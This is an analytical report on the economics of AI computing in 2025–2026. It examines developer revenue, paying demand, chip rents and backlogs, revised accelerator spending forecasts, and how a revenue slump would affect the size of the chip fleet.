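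You and Bye found that, apart from these two companies, every company devoted mainly to developing models, including the specialized Chinese ones, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 10% for China's leading six companies amounts to $10 billion out of $100 billion, which is more than six companies below $1 billion each could earn. The two findings are therefore consistent only if large technology groups with AI divisions earn most of that 10%. Exponential View put the revenue of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing double counting.

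Forecasts have mostly been too low so far. The Information once reported that OpenAI and Anthropic expected a combined $85 billion in revenue in 2027, and called the projection optimistic. Their combined run rate had passed that figure by August 2026. In October 2025, Dell, which sells AI servers, raised its forecast for the number of tokens processed worldwide in 2028 from 1 quadrillion to 57 quadrillion. By Kindig's count, usage was already running at more than twice the revised forecast in July 2026.

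### Users and payers

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users the same month, according to Sacra. Weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use, and neither figure separates people who ask a single question from people who work with AI all day. Use per person has also been rising. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the number of Gemini app users grew 44% while queries tripled, so the average user submitted about twice as many.

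Most of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI subsidizes hundreds of millions of them. The number who do pay can be roughly estimated from revenue. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, according to 张, and the $20-a-month Plus plan has the most subscribers. Sixty percent of the first quarter's $5.7 billion is $3.42 billion, or $1.14 billion a month. If every subscriber paid $20 a month, there would be 57 million subscribers, about 6% of weekly users. If all were on the cheapest plan, at $8, there would be 143 million, or 14%. The true share probably lies between these figures, although the $100 and $200 plans would pull it down.

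Counting firms raises similar problems. In a survey that asks whether firms use AI, a software company that spends millions a month on it and a shop whose owner drafts letters with a free chatbot would both answer yes. Counts of employees with access are also limited. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but that number does not show how many of them use it, or how often.

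Billing records avoid part of the problem because they show who paid. The Ramp AI Index, which Willison (2026) describes, estimates adoption from the bills of 70,000 companies that use Ramp's credit cards. In July 2026, 28% of these companies' spending on Anthropic's models went to Opus 4.8 and 8% to the more expensive Fable 5, which Willison takes as a sign that Fable's price had put buyers off. But the sample covers only Ramp's customers, and purchases through a cloud platform are likely to appear as payments to the platform. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud platforms, so card data could miss much of the spending by the largest buyers.

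Anthropic's filing shows that a small fraction of its customers provide most of its revenue. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each, averaging about $2.2 million, and together provided 74% of revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26%, spending roughly $230 each on average. About 250 customers spent more than $10 million each, as Rijo reports, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

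Much of the growth has come from the same customers buying more. Spending by Anthropic's existing customers rose ninefold, and its total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times its level a year earlier. If the two figures cover comparable customers and periods, over two thirds of that revenue came from customers who were already paying in 2025. Revenue can therefore multiply while the number of firms that pay for AI changes fairly little.

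### How much of the demand is for coding

The heaviest spending is in software development. Rijo reports from the filing that Anthropic's users on company accounts who do not write code spend less than $75 a month on average, an ordinary price for office software. A single programmer, by contrast, can keep several agents running all day and pay for every token.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed a revenue run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest driver of the company's growth. Anthropic's total run rate rose from $9 billion to more than $27 billion that quarter, so Claude Code alone made up somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the business. These figures don't give coding's exact share, but it must have been larger than Claude Code's, because other companies build programming tools on Claude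 and pay for it through the API.

Google's own engineers increased their daily token use sixfold in about two months. OpenAI for years earned almost all its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, but its finance chief told investors in August that business customers now provided most of it. Sales to businesses had grown 32% in July alone. The company had recently combined its coding tool, Codex, with ChatGPT in a single application.

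A market this concentrated can grow very fast, since a few thousand technically skilled buyers need little persuading or retraining, but it can also become saturated. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing that point. There is some evidence that demand is spreading to other work. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office tasks, in January 2026, and according to its filing, people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. But the $75 average suggests that office workers were not yet spending as much as programmers.

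### The best measure for premise 2

Booked revenue is the best available proxy for paying demand, provided prices cover the cost of serving customers. The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both appear to charge enough, Anthropic by a wide margin. According to 张, OpenAI kept 39% of its first-quarter revenue after direct costs, down from 42% in 2025. Those costs exclude developing the next model, so OpenAI could earn a positive margin on sales and still lose $9.3 billion on operations that quarter.

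Revenue is an imperfect guide to the size of the fleet. When prices fall, a dollar buys more computing, so the hardware needed to serve customers can grow faster than revenue. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of one of its models by 80% in July 2026. Some revenue may also not last. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and Anthropic may have to turn such customers away.

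How well premise 2 holds up depends on how adoption is measured. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. That is far slower than the growth in Google's token volume, which rose about sevenfold in the year to May 2026, but faster than the growth in users of its Gemini app, whose number a little more than doubled. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.6-fold in 2025, which falls between the two. Premise 2 is therefore most defensible if "adoption" means the amount customers spend, with booked revenue as the main measure and run rates as a provisional guide to the months since the last accounts. If computing power follows spending, it could grow very large on the budgets of a few thousand companies, especially their spending on AI for writing software.

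## Whether demand or supply limits the fleet today

Premise 2, that the size of the fleet follows the adoption of AI, holds only while demand is what limits the fleet's growth. If customers want more AI than the installed chips can provide, supply is the limit. The fleet then grows only as fast as manufacturers and builders can deliver it, which delays adoption.

Chip rents, order backlogs and idle hardware show whether supply or demand limits the fleet. When supply is short, rents rise, orders back up and providers ration use. Low demand pushes rents down and leaves chips idle. A chip normally loses value as newer ones do the same work for less, so a falling rent for an old chip is weak evidence of low demand, but a rising one is strong evidence of a shortage.

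Any test of whether demand or supply limits the fleet has to cover two markets, because developers rent chips from cloud companies and customers buy tokens from developers. A chip shortage alone doesn't show that paying demand exceeds what the fleet can serve. Developers may be competing for chips to use in research or to serve customers they expect next year, while today's customers already have all the tokens they want.

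### What the chips could produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated worldwide token output by assuming that all the GB200 and GB300 chips (part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation) sold by the end of 2025 were in about 48,000 racks and running a model like Kimi K2.6.

Suppose a GB200 rack handles B requests together, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request, two thirds of it for prefill. Moving data takes 0.5 milliseconds per request plus a fixed 869 milliseconds, nearly all of which goes on reading the model's weights a thousand times, once for each output token. The rack can do the prefill arithmetic for one batch while its memory is busy decoding another, so the time per batch is roughly the longer of the two totals:

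t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

With 100 requests, memory limits the speed. The batch takes 919 milliseconds, and the rack produces about 109,000 output tokens a second. At 869 requests the two totals are equal, and output peaks at about 667,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI then added refinements such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once. Its refined estimate was a little over 600,000 tokens a second per rack and 36 billion a second for all the chips.

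Real systems are slower, so Epoch AI calibrated the model against 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design. Epoch lowered the assumed efficiency of arithmetic and memory and added a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This cut the estimate for a GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens a second and the total to 20 billion. Longer requests reduce the total further because each one needs more arithmetic and more stored data.

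Google's total of 1.2 billion tokens a second probably includes input. To compare it with these output figures, Epoch AI assumed eight input tokens for each output token, which leaves about 130 million output tokens a second. The table applies the same method to Exponential View's worldwide estimate of 5 billion tokens a second, using the ratio in each row.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output the chips could produce per second | Output in worldwide traffic per second | Capacity divided by traffic |
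|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 36 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 31 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 13 |

In theory, even this part of the fleet could have served the world's traffic at least thirteen times over, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage. But that margin would nearly disappear if half the chips were used for research, peak traffic was twice the average, and the typical model needed three times as much computing as Kimi K2.6. These three numbers are illustrative, and traffic that goes to small models would leave more spare capacity.

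Epoch AI acknowledges most of these difficulties. It does not know how large the models behind the traffic are or how request lengths have changed. It guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, whose output tokens cost 7.5 times less. The calibration is also uncertain. Before it was applied, Epoch's model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average, though by less for the fastest systems, and the largest benchmark systems were much smaller than a full rack.

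### Whether demand is growing faster than supply

Epoch AI based its warning of a "compute crunch" mainly on growth rates. It expected the world's inference capacity, for a fixed model and request length, to grow 3.4-fold a year. Its two measures of demand, Google's token volume and Exponential View's worldwide total, had both been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples each year, so even if capacity started at thirteen times demand, demand would catch up in less than two and a half years.

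The tenfold figure is the weaker of the two. Google's published token totals rose about sevenfold in the year to May 2026, and since September 2025 they have grown at an annual rate of only about fourfold. Price cuts and cheaper small models also account for some of the growth, so demand for large models at a constant price may have risen more slowly than the token counts. Epoch AI makes the same point and adds that more efficient models both raise demand, by making new uses worthwhile, and lower it, by letting customers replace a large model with a small one.

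Supply has probably grown faster than Epoch AI projected, at least for agents. In November 2026, Li reported 4.6-fold growth in a year, though this figure is not directly comparable with the May projection. If it is about right, supply would keep up with Google's recent growth but still fall behind demand that grew tenfold.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software developers might use. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. If the roughly 14 million developers worldwide who use AI daily all used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

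The upper figure is far more than customers pay for today. At $300 a day each for 250 working days, those developers would spend more than $1 trillion a year, ten times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. The lower figure is much more plausible, since it would cost each developer about $12 a day at Kimi K2.6's prices, or about $42 billion a year in total. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate could produce enough tokens for the lower figure even with the longest requests.

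### OpenAI's capacity and revenue

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, argued that supply had been holding the company back. Friar gave its power capacity and annualized revenue for three years:

| End of year | Power capacity | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
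| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | more than $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar concluded that OpenAI's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. But compute and revenue would match just as closely if demand were the limit and OpenAI forecast its sales well and ordered capacity to suit. Better models could also drive both by attracting customers and investors. OpenAI was raising money to buy compute, so it had an interest in describing compute as the limit.

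Timing doesn't show whether demand or supply is the limit either. OpenAI had to order most of its 2025 capacity before it earned its 2025 revenue, so that revenue can't have caused the orders, but a forecast of it could have. OpenAI describes a loop in which compute improves the models, better models bring more use and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. Friar also wrote that "at times, capacity leads usage", and that OpenAI commits capital in stages as it sees real demand. Both remarks suggest that demand was sometimes the limit.

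The steady $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt partly reflects the choice of unit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year, or about seventeenfold over the two years, while revenue grew about tenfold, so revenue per unit of computing fell by roughly 40%. Research took a smaller share of computing power in 2025 than in 2024, so the capacity that served customers grew even faster than the total, and revenue lagged further behind it. If a shortage of chips for customers had been the only limit on sales, revenue should have kept pace with that capacity unless OpenAI cut its prices or gave more away to free users.

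A sudden change in demand is more informative than steady growth in both demand and supply, because capacity can't respond at once. In 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about sevenfold in eight months. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Demand clearly moved first. Revenue could also grow much faster than compute for a while, so a gigawatt of capacity does not correspond to a fixed amount of sales. But supply soon became the limit, at least for Anthropic's customers. The company had to cut users' quotas at peak hours, offer incentives for off-peak use and pay extra for short-term capacity.

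### Rents and backlogs

Rents across the market rose over the same period. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40% and that customers were rushing to secure chips from both large and small cloud companies. It attributed this to demand for Claude, wider use of open models and newly funded AI developers. According to Digital Citizen's approximate figures, the H100 went from just under $2 an hour in January to between $2 and $3 in late summer, and Nvidia's newer B200 went from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

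Later prices are higher, but they come from different measures. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual H100 rentals in mid-October with a median advertised rate of $3.53, which is 29% higher. By November 28 the B200's rent was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is an implied price and may not be comparable with the summer figures, but it is at least 64% higher. The B200's rent probably did rise, because this gap is much wider than the one between the two H100 measures.

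The cloud companies' own results support this. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that prices for CoreWeave's older chips, including the H100 generation, rose 30% to 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium and reported that 97.9% of its AI chips were in use. Both companies have an interest in reporting strong demand, but the renewals are good evidence because customers who could have left agreed to pay more. The 97.9% figure is weaker evidence because customers can rent chips and leave them idle.

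CoreWeave's backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, has also grown quickly. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reported a backlog of $104 billion in August, when the company called its near-term capacity "effectively sold out". By November the backlog was about $132.5 billion, roughly ten times the revenue CoreWeave expected for all of 2026, and the company was largely sold out through 2027. Oracle's backlog, which covers its whole business, was $664 billion.

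Backlogs are weaker evidence than rents, because they record what developers expect to need over several years, and those forecasts could be too high. Claims of unmet orders are weaker still. The television host Jim Cramer said CoreWeave's chief executive had described 2027 as ten times oversubscribed, but a customer that can't find chips will probably ask several suppliers, and each may count the same request.

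Token prices are less consistent evidence of a shortage than rents are. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models, yet in July OpenAI cut the price of one of its models by 80%. Such a deep cut makes sense during a shortage only if the model had become much cheaper to run or OpenAI had spare capacity. xAI had spare capacity in May, when it agreed to rent data centers to Anthropic. The shortage was therefore uneven, and worst for developers whose sales had grown faster than they had planned.

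### Which limit held when

The evidence for 2023 to 2025 is thin. Friar's account suggests that OpenAI was often short of compute. In November 2025 CoreWeave reported "insatiable demand" and expected to more than double its capital spending the following year, according to Fortune (2025). But an H100 still rented for less than $2 an hour at the turn of the year, so any shortage had not yet pushed rents to 2026 levels. Some developers were probably short of chips while supply and demand in the market as a whole were closer to balance.

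From early 2026 until at least late November, supply limited the market as a whole. Rents rose even for chips several years old, customers renewed at higher prices, and Anthropic rationed use. Li and Bye identify high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in making AI chips, and slow construction can delay the chips' use. In the last week of November, rents fell 5.7% for the B300, the most expensive Nvidia chip compared, but rose for the B200, H100 and H200. A one-week fall in one chip's rent is too little to show that the shortage was ending.

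So premise 2 does not describe 2026 well, since adoption partly had to wait for the fleet to grow. The evidence better fits a weaker version, in which demand limits how large the fleet can get and a supply shortage keeps it below that limit. Premise 4, that large fleets exist mainly where the economy depends heavily on AI, requires only that demand set this limit. However, the bidders who pushed up rents in 2026 were mostly developers and cloud companies acting on forecasts of demand, so the limit is only as reliable as those forecasts.

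## What happens to the fleet when AI revenue disappoints

Premise 3 is that the fleet's growth stalls if AI revenue disappoints. The autumn of 2026 tested this mildly. Revenue growth slowed at the largest developer, shares in AI infrastructure companies fell steeply, and forecasters lowered their estimates of future chip purchases. But AI revenue was still rising, so nobody has yet seen how chip buyers behave when it falls.

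### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The dollar increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. The third-quarter result disappointed only investors who had expected growth to continue at the second-quarter rate.

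Lower prices explain little of Anthropic's slowdown. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, and without them growth would have been about 52%. The capacity shortage that led the company to ration use may explain more. Expensive short-term capacity also helped push its operating expenses from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. If growth slowed because the company lacked chips rather than customers, the slowdown is poor evidence of weaker demand.

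Anthropic also kept ordering. Its spending commitments rose from $265 billion in the second quarter to the $895.4 billion it disclosed in November, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Anthropic may have signed many of these contracts before it knew how the quarter would end, but premise 3 gives little reason to expect commitments to more than triple while growth slowed.

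Shares in AI infrastructure companies began falling on October 14, and by November 20 the server maker Dell had lost about 51% of its value, according to Reuters' *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test* (2026). Dell's shares had still more than doubled since the start of the year. On November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 and the main index of chip companies had their largest one-day falls since March 2020, according to 钛媒体's *AI撞上美国“新世界”*.

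### How far forecasters cut their estimates

The largest published revision came from SemiAnalysis, which sells its forecasts to cloud companies, chipmakers and investors. On November 13, only 11 days after its previous update, it cut its estimates of worldwide spending on AI accelerators, the chips that run and train models. The revised figures below come from *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) and *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026). The earlier figure for 2030 comes from *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测* (东方财富网, 2026), and the earlier figures for 2027 to 2029 are calculated from the percentage cuts.

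| Year | Earlier forecast | Revised forecast | Cut | Growth on previous year, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about $392 billion | $392 billion | almost none | |
| 2027 | $774 billion | $627 billion | 19% | 60% |
| 2028 | $1,053 billion | $758 billion | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | $1,349 billion | $796 billion | 41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1,531 billion | $923 billion | 40% | 16% |

The cuts remove about $1.6 trillion over four years, yet spending still rises every year. Growth comes close to stopping only in 2029.

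Other forecasters disagree about how soon the slowdown will come. JPMorgan expects AI capital spending, which includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips, to almost double to nearly $1.4 trillion in 2027, then grow much more slowly from 2028. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

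Computing power also falls less than dollar forecasts suggest. SemiAnalysis cut its 2030 spending forecast by 40%, but it cut its estimate of silicon area, the total area of the processor chips in all accelerators sold, by only 15%, and its estimate of the high-bandwidth memory those accelerators need by 12%. The cuts in spending and area imply that buyers will pay about 29% less per unit of area than SemiAnalysis had expected. On a proportional basis, this lower price accounts for about two thirds of the 2030 spending cut. Some of the price drop reflects a change in the mix of chips, since Nvidia's expensive chips make up two thirds of the lost area. In 2028, however, the cut in memory volume (30%) slightly exceeds the cut in spending.

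### Separating demand, financing, permits and parts

SemiAnalysis gave most weight to slower growth in developers' revenue and to tighter financing. It lowered its revenue estimates for the whole industry, then lowered its forecast of the computing capacity developers would add so that their revenue could plausibly cover the cost. SemiAnalysis therefore assumed that capacity follows revenue, which is roughly premise 3. Its forecast shows that well-informed analysts find the premise reasonable, but it is not independent evidence that the premise is true.

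SemiAnalysis cut its forecast even though it remained more optimistic than most investors about what developers would earn, because the average investor's expectations determine which projects can raise money. Projects without a hyperscaler's promise to rent the capacity suffered most. Smaller cloud companies were paying close to 15% on unsecured bonds in October, according to 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*. One company building a cluster for Anthropic also had to offer investors a return of about 15%, while the best-protected lenders in Anthropic's TPU deal had accepted 5.75%.

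Part of that increase had nothing to do with AI. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5%, which makes all long-term borrowing more expensive. But investors had also become more selective. Rike and Buchanan report that OpenAI raised far less than the $30 billion it sought in a funding round, and *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) describes cloud companies that Nvidia helped finance as having more trouble raising money. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated that companies other than hyperscalers were taking on nearly half of the demand for new construction, so more expensive credit for them could slow a good part of the buildout.

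Regulation limits additions to the fleet even when revenue is strong. In the midterms, Democrats won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, all states with heavy data-center construction, and Lee (2026), in *US voters' backlash against data centers tests AI growth and Musk's empire*, connects the results with anger over the industry's use of electricity and water. Texas had already stopped issuing environmental permits for data centers in September, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new rules. Just before the vote, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimated that her moratorium could extend the freeze to between eight months and nearly a year.

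In response to the results, SemiAnalysis pushed back its forecast for 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity that it had expected between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That is about 6% of the 96 gigawatts it had expected in the country over 2027 and 2028, which fits its view that regulation mattered less than revenue or financing. Local bans may also be less severe than they look. In September, SemiAnalysis had found about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with restrictions but expected delays for only 1.5 gigawatts of it.

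Ordinary construction delays seem to have contributed little to the revision. SemiAnalysis rejected widely repeated claims that half of the US data centers due in 2026 were running late. Its forecast for the hyperscalers' own North American sites at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% over six months. Parts are a more serious constraint. Patel expected shortages of memory and substrates, the layered boards on which manufacturers mount chips, to hold back construction, possibly until 2028. A recovery in AI revenue would make data centers easier to finance but would not speed up permits or the supply of memory chips.

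### Why a lower forecast is not yet a smaller fleet

When forecasters cut their projections, they remove chips that nobody has bought yet. SemiAnalysis left its 2026 forecast almost unchanged. According to Barkin and colleagues, about three quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in 2027 in the 20 largest US state markets was under construction by November. Most of the 62.2 gigawatts they expected in 2028 was not yet under construction, which helps explain why the larger cuts start in that year.

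Hyperscalers' own chip programs also held up. SemiAnalysis did not change its 2027 and 2028 forecasts for Amazon's Trainium AI chip or the number of chips it expects Broadcom to ship. It cut Broadcom's expected revenue by 11% only because it expects cheaper memory to lower the chips' selling price. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon had also signed about $754 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to The Primer Desk.

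The companies that rent out chips did not report weaker business either. Oracle and CoreWeave still had little capacity to spare, and CoreWeave raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $13.0 billion and $13.3 billion, as Thoelcke reports. When customers are already waiting for capacity, demand can weaken considerably before any racks sit empty. The wait gets shorter first, and then rental prices begin to fall.

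Capital Economics argues that the long construction times of data centers will also soften a downturn. A developer with a half-finished building has already spent much of the money and earns nothing until it opens, so it will usually finish construction if demand for AI services is still growing. But forecasts can become self-fulfilling because they influence lenders. A lender who expects lower revenue in 2028 may refuse a loan in 2027, which would prevent a project from starting that year.

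### What a slump does to chips already installed

The money an owner has paid for a chip is a sunk cost, since switching the chip off will not bring it back. The owner therefore does best to run the chip as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity, repairs and staff. A company deciding whether to buy a new chip also has to recover the purchase price.

Buying new AI capacity requires far more income than running capacity that already exists. Building a gigawatt cost more than $60 billion in 2026, up from about $40 billion in 2024, according to 李. Spread over five years without interest, $60 billion is $12 billion a year. A gigawatt running at full load all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $0.9 billion at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If repairs and staff bring the total running cost to $2 billion a year, a new buyer would need annual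 income of about $14 billion, while an existing owner would keep running the capacity for anything above $2 billion.

Rents could fall by 80% and still cover the cost of running the chips. Chip purchases would stop long before that, and many owners would go bankrupt. Their hardware would pass to new owners who don't need to earn as much from it. If a creditor seizes a gigawatt of hardware and sells it for $15 billion, the buyer needs about $5 billion a year to cover running costs and recover the price over five years, so it can undercut owners who paid full price.

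Falling prices also mean that revenue can fall while use grows. If the price of a token fell by 60% and customers used twice as many tokens, developers' revenue would fall by a fifth. Whether customers would respond so strongly is uncertain. Anthropic's third quarter is a little encouraging, since the $600 million in price reductions was small compared with about $6 billion of growth from other causes, mostly higher use. But most of that higher use may have come from better models rather than lower prices. Developers could also move spare chips to research.

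As token prices fall in a slump, the oldest chips would be the first to become unprofitable to run, because they use more electricity per token. But owners often retire old chips to free scarce power for better ones, and in a slump they would have less reason and less money to do that. Some old chips might therefore stay in service longer than they would in a boom.

### Fiber-optic cable and the life of a chip

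Something similar happened to fiber-optic networks after 2000. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay cable, relying on forecasts of internet traffic that proved far too high. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and the price of long-distance capacity collapsed. But the cable stayed in the ground, and new owners who bought networks for a fraction of their construction cost could sell capacity cheaply while internet traffic kept growing.

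The telecom bust also shows how a slump can spread to suppliers. Lucent, then a leading maker of telecom equipment, had $8.1 billion in outstanding loans and guarantees to its customers when the bust began, according to The Primer Desk. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments for a single OpenAI campus. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia might owe that money just as its orders were falling. The chips would still work, but Nvidia would find it much harder to finance the next campus.

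The comparison with fiber is weaker in two ways. Much of the fiber was unused when the crash came, whereas AI chips were in short supply in late 2026. Fiber also lasts for decades, and engineers kept increasing the capacity of existing cable by replacing the equipment at each end. A chip's peak speed is fixed when it leaves the factory, although better software and more efficient models can get more work out of it. Surplus chips would therefore stay useful for years rather than decades.

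How many years a chip can keep earning money is uncertain, but the evidence from 2026 suggests more than four. According to Jim Cramer, whom Thoelcke quotes, CoreWeave's chief executive expected Nvidia chips bought four years earlier to earn the company more in 2027 than in any year since the purchase. CoreWeave was also renting out older chips at higher prices, including Nvidia's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. Anthropic's lenders were willing to finance TPUs on a five-year lease.

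All of this evidence comes from a shortage, when even slow chips are in demand. It shows that old chips can physically keep working and that software still supports them, but not what a six-year-old chip would earn in a glut. The secondhand remark also deserves some caution, since it comes from a company that owns many old chips.

### The arithmetic of a slump

The size of the fleet after a fall in spending depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of today's stock that arrived in the past year, s the new level of yearly spending as a fraction of last year's, and g the factor by which the computing power a dollar buys grows each year. If nobody retires any chips, two years multiply the stock by

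1 + a × s × (g + g²).

Suppose the stock tripled in the past year, so two thirds of it is less than a year old (a = 2/3), and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year (g = 1.3). Then g + g² = 2.99. If spending stays flat (s = 1), the stock triples again in two years. If spending halves and stays there (s = 1/2), the stock still doubles in two years.

The same method gives a rough idea of the real fleet. If purchases in 2026 follow their recent trend, the stock will reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, including 33 million bought that year. The table assumes 30% improvement a year and no retirements. Its first two rows apply the growth in SemiAnalysis's spending forecasts to the 33 million.

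| Spending on chips in 2027 and 2028 | Stock at end of 2027, millions | Stock at end of 2028, millions |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast | 138 | 287 |
| SemiAnalysis's revised forecast | 122 | 229 |
| Flat at the 2026 level | 96 | 152 |
| Half the 2026 level | 74 | 102 |
| One fifth of the 2026 level | 62 | 73 |

On these assumptions, the November revision leaves the fleet about 20% smaller at the end of 2028 than it would otherwise have been, but the fleet still grows more than fourfold in two years. If spending is halved, the fleet still nearly doubles but ends up little more than a third as large as under the earlier forecast. Anyone who had planned on 287 million would face a severe shortfall, even though the world would have more computing power than ever.

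Even without the 30% improvement, the fleet would still grow by about 60% in two years on half the spending. Improvement could also be faster than 30% in a slump, because chipmakers would have to lower their prices. In SemiAnalysis's revised forecast, silicon area grows 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows 21% and 5%, which implies that the price per unit of area falls by about a third each year. The memory shortage could slow improvement, at least until manufacturers open new factories.

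Retirements would barely change the figures in the table, because only about 7 million H100-equivalents in the fleet date from before 2025. Even if owners scrapped all of them by the end of 2028 and spending fell to a fifth of its 2026 level, the fleet would still have grown.

Premise 3 is therefore true only of a very deep slump. If spending fell by four fifths, the fleet would still grow by just under 20% a year, which could be called a stall after a tripling. The fleet would shrink only if purchases stopped almost completely or stayed very low for about as long as a chip lasts. If every chip lasted exactly five years and spending stayed at a fifth of its 2026 level, the fleet would keep growing until 2031, when the 33 million H100-equivalents bought in 2026 reached the end of their lives and only about 25 million arrived to replace them. Weak revenue would slow additions years before it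 reduced the number of chips available to run AI.

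## Capacity built or used without paying AI customers

Many AI chips do work other than serving paying demand, which Premise 1 gives as the reason companies buy AI computing capacity. AI developers use chips for research, Google and Meta use them to choose advertisements, and some governments buy them as a matter of national policy. The size of each exception is best measured against all the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025, probably about 16 million H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI has estimated who used them.

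### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development, compared with about $2 billion for inference. Only about $500 million of the research money went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research.

In July 2024 The Information put OpenAI's inference costs at $4 billion. It based that figure on a source who said that ChatGPT ran on about 290,000 of the 350,000 A100-equivalents in a cluster OpenAI rented from Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2024). Epoch AI's later figure of $1.8 billion is less than half as large. It is probably better because it comes from reports on all of OpenAI's compute spending rather than on one cluster.

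In every case below, research took at least half of the compute.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | 71% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | about $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 73% |
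| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's 2025 split comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), though another Epoch AI analysis assumes only 40% of the company's compute goes to inference. Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from the documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's 2025 figures are based on press reports.

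*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion and estimates that less than a third of it went to serving customers. The $2.4 billion that Kahn reports for serving customers would be 27% of that bill. Kahn's $9.7 billion for research is larger than the entire bill, so it presumably includes research costs other than compute. The share of compute spending that served customers was therefore closer to a quarter than to the fifth calculated from Kahn's two figures.

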